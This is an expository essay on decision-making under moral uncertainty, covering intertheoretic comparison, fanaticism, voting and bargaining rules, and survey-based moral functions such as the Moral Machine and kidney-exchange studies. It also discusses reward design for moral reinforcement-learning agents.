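Some theories provide no measure of how much better one option is than another. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid lying and theft without indicating how much worse one is than the other. MacAskill and colleagues sort theories by how much information they provide, and apply expected choiceworthiness only where differences in value are meaningful and comparable across theories. They use other rules in other cases, including a voting rule for theories that only rank the options.

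Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, looks for one method of comparing theories that works in every case. Using only rankings discards information that some theories provide, while inventing numbers for a theory that only ranks options adds claims that aren't part of the theory. Carr also doubts that a theory that only ranks options deserves any credence. Such a theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school. But it couldn't show that the difference between the two gifts is small and the difference between either gift and the bombing is enormous.

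She thinks a good theory is more likely to have imprecise numbers than none, and represents it with a set of functions, like the rescue staff who valued a promise at between one and six lives. This creates a new problem when a person is unsure between two imprecise theories. In Carr's example, each theory has two functions and a credence of one half. To calculate an expected value, we have to pair a function from one theory with a function from the other:

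| Functions paired (theory 1, theory 2) | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First, first | 4.5 | 1 |
| Second, second | 0 | 2 |
| First, second | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second, first | 2 | 1.5 |

Suppose an option is permissible if it is best on at least one pairing. If we use the first two rows, both A and B are permissible, but if we use the last two, only A is. Neither theory determines how its functions should be paired with a rival's.

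Using all four pairings avoids the choice but can lose comparisons we can make. Suppose two theories value self-realization in the same imprecise way, and one of them also values happiness. An option that produces both must be worth more on the theory that values both. Yet if we pair a low value for self-realization on that theory with a high value on the other, the option comes out worth less. Carr prefers to extend her proposal about hypotheses and let a person describe them as imprecise in particular ways from the start. Aboodi's demand for justification applies to this version too.

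The exchange rate between theories may also be inexact, even when each theory is exact. If keeping the promise is worth anything from 5 to 10 of theory 1's units on theory 2, some utility functions rank saving the five higher and others rank keeping the promise higher. Because these functions disagree, the coordinator has no ranking of the two rescues, even though each theory ranks them.

### Small credences and extreme theories

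If a theory assigns large enough values, it can determine the choice even if it is unlikely to be true. Makins describes a lottery winner who can give the money to an effective malaria charity or to close relatives. On an impartial theory, which has a credence of 0.4, the charity is worth 1,000 and the relatives 10. On a theory that favours the family, which has a credence of 0.6, the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. The charity has the higher expected value, 424 against 40 for the relatives, although the more credible theory favours the relatives.

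Many people will accept that result, because so much more is at stake on the impartial theory. But the same arithmetic applies to theories that hardly anyone takes seriously. Suppose the coordinator has a credence of one in a million in a theory on which launching a boat on a Sunday is 100 million units worse than not launching it. That adds an expected loss of 100 to any Sunday rescue, which is far more than anything else at stake in the boat case. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism or swamping. Ranking the theories' demands in a vector wouldn't solve it, because any credence in a demand at the top level would then decide the matter.

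MacAskill and colleagues argue that such results may be correct, even if they are hard to accept. The comparison problem also makes it hard to say which theories are extreme. We could divide the Sunday theory's numbers by a billion without changing anything within the theory, but it would then have almost no influence on the coordinator's decision.

### Rules that avoid comparison

The simplest rule that needs no exchange rate is to follow the theory one has the most credence in, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Many people seem to do this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. Under this rule, the coordinator would save the five regardless of the units.

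The usual objection is that the rule ignores the stakes, but this assumes that we can compare stakes across theories. Another objection concerns how we count theories. Suppose someone gives utilitarianism a credence of 10%, and divides the other 90% equally among ten theories that all give priority to the worse off but differ slightly over how much. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, even if the other ten agree about the choice she faces. Gustafsson answers that if the ten theories ought to count as one, we must have a principle for grouping them, and we can add that principle to the rule.

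Riedener identifies a further problem. Suppose someone has a credence of two-thirds in theory 1 and one-third in theory 2. On theory 1, A and B are equally good and both better than C. On theory 2, A is better than B and C, which are equally good. If her overall ranking respects unanimity, A is better than B, and B is better than C. But on theory 1, any gamble between A and C is worse than B, however small the chance of C. If she follows theory 1, her favourite theory, and uses theory 2 only to break ties, she in effect gives theory 1 lexical priority. She will therefore prefer B to every such gamble, which violates continuity.

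Voting uses more of what she believes. The Borda rule scores an option on each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and weights the scores by credence. Suppose three theories rank the coordinator's options, from best to worst, as follows:

- credence 0.40: the five, the draw, the one
- credence 0.35: the one, the draw, the five
- credence 0.25: the draw, the one, the five

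The draw scores 0.5, saving the one scores −0.1 and saving the five scores −0.4. So the coordinator should hold the draw, even though she should save the five according to her favourite theory.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose imagining a representative for each theory, who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory and can bargain with the others. If Jane has a credence of 60% in a theory that favours deworming children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens, the representatives have nothing to trade, so she splits her donation 60–40. If each theory values its own charity at five times the other per dollar, maximizing expected choiceworthiness would instead have her give everything to deworming.

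When the options are indivisible, each representative gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the credence. Suppose a flood has trapped giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and there is time to protect only one shaft fully. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. The options are worth:

| | Animals equal | Giraffes count more |
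|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Protect neither shaft | 16 | 8 |

If the person has equal credence in the two theories, a lottery between the theories' favourite options is worth 15 to one representative and 7.5 to the other. Both representatives would do better by agreeing to protect neither shaft, which saves some animals of each kind, so the person should protect neither.

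When several deals are possible, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the representatives' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying one theory's numbers by ten makes every product ten times as large, so the same deal wins. The rule therefore doesn't need an exchange rate, and a theory gains no influence by having enormous numbers.

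In the original boat case, the two representatives have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues say the coordinator could either hold a lottery with a 70% chance of saving the five or simply choose the option most likely to win it. They disagree about using a lottery that might require killing someone, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

Bargaining also depends on which choices we consider together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend a million dollars on homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction. One theory gives much more weight to the choice about money, and the other to the choice about killing. If she considers both choices at once, each theory's representative gives way on the choice that matters less to its theory, so she lets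 the two die and funds the work on extinction. If she considers them separately, the representatives have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that she should consider together all the plans she can decide on now.

### Worse by every theory

Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory, but he now rejects it because it can recommend a plan that is worse than another plan according to every theory the person has any credence in.

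Suppose the coordinator gives two theories equal credence. She is about to read a new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. The choice she faces afterwards will depend on which theory the argument supports:

| | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the argument supports theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| | Down | 4 | 4 |
| If the argument supports theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
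| | Down | 4 | 4 |

If she follows the more credible theory, she will choose Up in either case. But before she reads the argument, she can work out that this plan is worse than choosing Down in both cases, whichever theory is correct. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while choosing Down in both cases is worth 4. The same figures apply if theory 2 is true, so she does not need to compare one theory's numbers with the other's.

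With two options, the Borda rule and both methods of normalization also favour the more credible theory, so they recommend the same plan. The bargaining rule does too if she considers each choice separately and picks the more probable result of the lottery. Her later choice oddly depends on the argument she reads, but Gustafsson gives a longer example that avoids this. In it, a separate random event determines which choice she faces, and the same rules recommend a plan worth 5.3 on each theory when another plan is worth 6.

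She could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore what she learns from the argument, and that it is hard to see why the moment she made the plan should have special authority.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem even if the exchange rate is arbitrary, as long as it stays the same. Let one unit on theory 2 be worth k units on theory 1. The coordinator chooses Up in the first case only if k is below 0.5, and in the second only if k is above 2, so no single value of k leads her to choose Up in both. Gustafsson concludes that the rule may still be the best available, although he also mentions the possibility that rational people must be certain of one moral theory.

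The credences must also stay fixed, at least within a single choice. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) describes a firefighting robot that can save either a supply of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. Both of the robot's moral theories rank the left room higher. Act utilitarianism, which requires the robot to work out the consequences of each act, assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. A theory that combines rules with such calculations assigns 4 to the left room and 3 to the right.

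The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second. Because it has little computing power, Szabo and Modgil reduce the weight of any evaluation that relies on predicting consequences. For the left room, both theories rely on prediction, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the second theory has a simple rule about saving lives, so its weight rises to 0.87. The left room then scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the right room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot goes to the right room, although both theories favour the left.

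Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules can violate unanimity when credences vary between actions in this way. They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a group does better in every category but worse overall, because its members are concentrated in the harder categories. They don't think the violation is necessarily a fault. But the violation depends on giving the same theory a weight of 0.4 for one room and 0.87 for the other in a single choice, and a theory can't be more likely to be true of one room than of the other. If the robot's predictions are unreliable, we can instead adjust the probabilities of the outcomes within each theory and keep one credence per theory. Expected choiceworthiness will then always respect unanimity.

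### Using a person's own desires

If a fixed exchange rate is useful but the theories don't supply one, it may have to come from the person who is choosing. Makins suggests replacing each theory's numbers with the strength of the agent's desires, supposing the theory is true. The coordinator would ask how much she would want to keep the promise if theory 2 were true, given everything that matters to her, including her moral commitments and her own interests. She would do the same for theory 1, weight each answer by her credence in that theory, and add the results.

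All the numbers then describe one person's desires, so she doesn't have to compare the value one theory gives to lives with the value another gives to promises. The method also works for the Ten Commandments, which assign no values, because she can still consider how strongly she would want to avoid lying if God had forbidden it. And she need not care about a theory's demands in proportion to its numbers, so the theory about Sundays will dominate her decision only if she would care enormously about Sundays were it true.

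Richard Bradley argues that a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things, and that we can't compare evaluations made from different standpoints. Makins replies that we make such comparisons all the time, for example when we say that a trip to the beach would be more desirable on a sunny day than on a rainy one.

The drawback is that someone who cares very little about morality will have a utility function that hardly reflects it. Makins accepts this because he wants to explain how people can best achieve their own aims, and he allows that we may still criticize those aims. But anyone who wants to be fully conscientious still faces the comparison problem. She may know how strongly she would want to keep the promise if theory 2 were true, and still wonder how strongly she should want to keep it.

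### One function for everyone?

Expected choiceworthiness gives everyone the same function only if they share both their credences and their exchange rates. The two coordinators had the same credences but differed over Riedener's calibrating judgement, so one kept the promise and the other saved the five. On Makins's proposal, the function is personal by design. If we normalize over the available options, even one person's function can change when a new option becomes available.

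The most promising common function combines a universal scale with the credences people ought to have. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether their rule should use a person's actual credences or the ones her evidence supports. If it uses the credences supported by evidence, people with the same evidence could share a function, provided the evidence supports exactly one set of credences. Gustafsson's point about theories that differ only in how much everything matters suggests that the evidence does not. People with different evidence would still have different functions, and each person's function would change with her evidence.

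Szabo and Modgil treat a credence as the share of a population that favours a theory, so that they don't have to rely on one person's beliefs. If 70% of the people in a town favour theory 1 and 30% favour theory 2, the town could use one function for everyone. The town would still need an exchange rate between the theories, and the 70% would have no reason to think the function was true.

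## Functions built from chosen factors: surveys, organ allocation and machines

Some researchers have tried to find the factors and weights for a single moral function by asking people. The researchers describe many moral choices, record the answers and fit a function that predicts the answers people give, hoping that a machine could use it.

### The Moral Machine

The largest of these projects was a website about driverless cars, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and the user chose which of two groups the car would kill.

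The designers chose nine factors. They varied whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness and social status. They also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. For each factor, Awad and colleagues measured how much it changed the probability that users would spare a group, averaged over the other factors.

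Users were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. In a choice between the two, that means sparing the young about three times in four. The other very strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Users moderately preferred to spare people crossing legally, and slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters: a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster that includes Latin America and France. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker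 preference for humans over pets than those in the other two.

The nine average effects aren't enough to give a rule for driving a car, because averaging hides any interactions between factors and the size of each effect depends on the range the designers chose. We can't use a preference for the young over the elderly to infer how users would choose between people of thirty and forty. The scenarios also left out uncertainty about who would die and who was a child or a doctor, and none of the characters was related to the user.

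A more basic objection is that the designers fixed the factors and the possible answers in advance. Users had to pick one of two outcomes, so someone who thought the car should choose at random, as Taurek might, could not say so. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray tested this objection in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020) by letting people choose to treat the two sides equally. Most wanted cars to ignore age, sex and status. Part of the apparent preference for some lives over others therefore came from the form of the question.

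In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths searched the data for factors that a simple model misses. They trained a neural network on the users' decisions and looked for dilemmas where it predicted well and a simpler model predicted badly. The users' choices in those dilemmas followed a pattern that the simpler model had missed. For example, users seemed to hold illegal crossing against adults more than against children. This method can reveal new combinations of the features on the screen, but not the importance of a feature that the designers never showed.

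### Asking the public for the factors

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors, and a computer program looks for the swaps that give the most patients a transplant. When several sets of swaps tie, the program needs another way to choose between them. Researchers in one study began by asking people which factors should count in that choice.

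Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people to name four features of patients that a policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The most popular answers were:

| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use | 53 | 5 |
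| General health | 44 | 9 |
| Having dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

The researchers still influenced the list. Their instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to suggest it. They also grouped the answers into categories, removed features that the American exchange already used, and kept only the top three. The final function left out whether patients had children, though some people had raised this.

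They then gave each of the three features two levels. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient, and another 289 people chose between every pair of them. To turn the 8,092 answers into weights, the researchers gave each kind of patient a score p such that

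probability of choosing patient i over patient j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1. An otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the healthy patient 1/1.236, or about 81%, of the time. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer got 0.003.

These scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more important it is to save that patient. If nearly everyone slightly prefers the first patient, the first patient's score will be many times the second's. Freedman and colleagues make this point, and also note that nobody was asked to compare, say, two patients of one kind with three of another. They therefore used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants, which gives the number of transplants lexical priority.

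In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had about the same chance without the scores, but when the program used them, it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match.

The researchers also tried evenly spaced scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. The two sets of scores can still rank options differently. Suppose the program can match either a top-scoring patient and a bottom-scoring one, or two patients of the second-best kind. The first option has the higher total under the original scores (1.003 to 0.472), but the second does under the evenly spaced scores (1.998 to 1.993). Such cases made little difference in the simulations, but the size of the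 scores would matter much more in an exchange that used them to decide whether one transplant was worth more than two.

A single set of weights also hides disagreement among the people surveyed. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, instead estimates a distribution of preference functions and draws one to set the weights each time the program runs. Minority views then sometimes determine who gets a kidney, but two similar patients may fare differently because of the draw.

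### Answers that change

If a survey is to supply weights, people should give the same answer each time they are asked the same question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one case, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent, and had waited five years. The second would gain twenty years, had no dependents, and had waited three. The patients also differed in body weight and in how much they would be able to work. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, and on average a participant went against their own more frequent answer about 14% of the time. Individuals hardly ever changed their answers on cases where nearly everyone agreed.

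Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Answers to the same question changed 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when several features favoured each patient. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, though the correlation was small (−0.12). Models fitted to only sixty answers will differ somewhat by chance, so the growing disagreement is better evidence of real change than the fact that they differ at all.

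The fitted functions were less accurate for people whose choices changed over time. A model trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, and they may have done so because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should follow the first kind of change but not the second, and that no one can tell from choices alone which kind occurred.

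### Rules that a weighted sum misses

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which twenty members of the public explained their kidney allocation choices. Most thought that giving each feature a weight described their method well, but they couldn't say what the weights were. Their explanations also included rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum.

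Several people cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. We can still add up the factors if we replace the number of dependents with a factor that is 1 if there are any and 0 if there are none. Other rules are harder to accommodate. For example, one participant gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar. A patient's score would then depend on the other patient, so giving each patient a fixed score couldn't capture this rule.

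Another participant looked at years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. This resembles lexical priority but can lead to a cycle. Suppose "close" means within five years, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 16 | 1 |
| Cleo | 12 | 2 |

The rule ranks Ben above Ana because their years are close and he has a dependent. It ranks Cleo above Ben for the same reason. But it ranks Ana above Cleo, because a gap of eight years is not close. No utility function can represent this rule, because its rankings form a cycle. Someone who notices the cycle may change the rule, so the interviewee's considered view may still have a utility function. But a researcher who fits one is correcting her stated method as well as describing it.

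*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can represent some of these rules. It learns how a person transforms each feature, for example by ignoring everything above a threshold, and then adds up the results. It can also let one feature change how another counts. In the model fitted to one participant, years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

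On artificial data from simulated people who followed such rules, the new model predicted 89% of choices, compared with 85% for a standard model with fixed weights. On data from real people, the two models performed almost equally well, with 90% each in one study and 90% against 89% in another. So a weighted sum can predict choices well without describing how people make them, much as two moral theories can reach the same verdicts for different reasons. The difference between the models matters for a machine meant to justify its choices to patients, even when their predictions are the same.

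### Adding or multiplying

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested two ways to combine the interests of different groups. They told participants in the United States about three proposals that a health department was considering, each of which would affect three groups of the same size. In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

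| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The researchers call the sum utilitarian. They use the product to represent contractualism, the view that everyone involved should be able to agree to an arrangement. The product is Nash's formula, used earlier to pick a deal between representatives of moral theories. The second proposal scores best on the sum, and the third scores best on the product.

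When the formulas disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. The product's share rose to between 67% and 76% among participants who saw charts of the proposals, even when the chart was designed to make the sums easy to see.

The result without charts needs some caution because many people apparently found the numbers hard to use. When both formulas recommended the same proposal, only 42% of the answers given without charts matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. The question also asked for the "best compromise", and a person could think the third proposal was the best compromise but the second was the best policy.

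The answers also don't show that people reject utilitarianism. Moore and colleagues note that the product ranks proposals as a sum of logarithms would, so a utilitarian who thinks each extra dollar does a group less good than the one before could add up welfare and still choose the third proposal. We would need to know how much welfare the dollars produce to tell the two views apart.

The product also depends on where we start counting. Suppose every group will save another $100 whichever proposal the department adopts, and we include that in the table. The second proposal now has the higher product, at 101 × 201 × 201, or about 4.08 million, compared with 151³, or about 3.44 million, for the third. The second has the higher sum with or without the extra $100. Anyone who multiplies needs a reason for choosing a particular starting point, such as what each group would get if there were no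 agreement.

The choice of formula may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues roughly estimate that the two formulas would give different results in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine and 15% of cases from a large collection of everyday dilemmas.

### From what people judge to what is right

A German government commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Most users of the Moral Machine did distinguish by age, but a record of what people chose can't refute a rule about what cars may do. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but warn of a backlash when a car that ignores age kills a child.

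People's judgements might still be evidence of what is right. Freedman and colleagues mention a tradition that treats votes as estimates of an underlying truth. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a large majority is very probably right. But people's moral errors often have common causes, and collecting more answers averages out random errors but not shared ones. In the Moral Machine, users in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. It seems more likely that living with inequality affects people's judgements than that status matters more morally in unequal countries.

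Surveys also can't settle which factors belong in the function when people disagree about them. In the kidney interviews, some participants thought parents deserve priority because a parent's life supports other lives, while others thought this unfair to people without children. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) describes the lack of consensus on such factors as an unresolved problem in kidney allocation, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) notes that disagreement and hesitation persist even in carefully controlled experiments. A fitted function can average the two views about parents, but perhaps neither side would accept the compromise as correct.

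### One reward or several

Engineers can also write a moral function themselves and train a machine to maximize it. In reinforcement learning, an artificial agent tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each. It learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state of its surroundings. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. Some researchers add rewards for what is morally good and penalties for what is morally bad.

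Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a single moral reward allows only one kind of moral reason. People usually think an act can be good in one respect and bad in another. Going for a run, for example, is uncomfortable but healthy, and a single number for the run shows neither fact. An agent with a single reward can justify an action only by reporting that it got the most reward.

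Different outcomes can get the same score. At the rescue station's rates of one point per life and two points for keeping a promise, saving three people scores 3, and so does saving one person and keeping a promise to him. If we store the outcomes as (3, 0) and (1, 1), with lives first and promises second, we can see the difference. We also need these separate counts to recalculate the scores if the station changes its rates. For example, if it decides that a promise is worth only one life, the scores become 3 and 2.

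Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have built agents with a list, or vector, of rewards, one for each value. The agents give the values lexical priority in a fixed order. Knoks and Slavkovik think this is an improvement because it allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they doubt that moral factors have the same order of importance in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in another situation a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

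Defenders of a single reward can reply that one number is enough to score any consistent policy, meaning one that always selects the same action in the same state. If we give that action a reward of 1 in each state and every other action 0, an agent that maximizes its total reward will follow the policy. This works whether the policy comes from a vector of values, a list of duties or anything else. But like the function that gave 1 to permissible options and 0 to the rest, this reward doesn't explain any of the choices.

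The reply also has a limit when more than one policy is acceptable. Suppose a hospital may always favour younger patients or always favour those who have waited longest, but mustn't mix the two rules. If a reward depends only on the current patients and makes both consistent policies best, both actions must be equally good in every choice, so the agent could follow one rule on Monday and the other on Tuesday without losing any reward. David Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that some requirements on sets of policies cannot be expressed by any reward of this kind. The hospital can solve the problem by including past decisions in the description of each state, just as we could keep a single ranking despite menu-dependent choices by describing the options more fully.

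An agent with a vector of rewards still needs a rule for weighing them, so the reply is mostly right about behaviour. But the objection is right about explanation, because people can inspect the factors and change the rule. An agent could also compare several sets of weights and ask for supervision when they favour different choices, as Eckersley recommends.

### Planning with several moral theories

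Vectors usually represent every value as a number. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that uses a different kind of information for each moral theory. For utilitarianism it might use numbers, while for a theory of duties it records only whether an act violates a duty. The people responsible for approving the machine choose the theories and rank them, with ties allowed.

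The planner follows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's suggestion to judge a decision by imagining how we would look back on it from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against an action if, by some theory, another action could have led to something better and was less likely to go wrong. The planner prefers the action with the lowest probability of such an outcome, rather than calculating expected choiceworthiness.

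In their test case, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death is valued at −10, stealing at once has an expected value of −5 and waiting has −8.4. A utilitarian would therefore tell Hal to steal, but under a theory that forbids theft he should wait.

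Hal waits if the theory that forbids stealing ranks higher, and steals if utilitarianism does. If they rank equally, stealing gives him grounds for regret however it turns out, because he might have avoided it. Waiting gives him grounds for regret only if he dies, which has a probability of 84%. Between these two plans, the procedure therefore favours waiting, since the chance of having grounds for regret is 84% rather than 100%.

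Like voting between theories, this method needs no exchange rate between deaths and thefts, and for the same reason it doesn't account for how much is at stake. If each death were valued at −1,000 instead of −10, the two probabilities would not change, and Hal would still wait.
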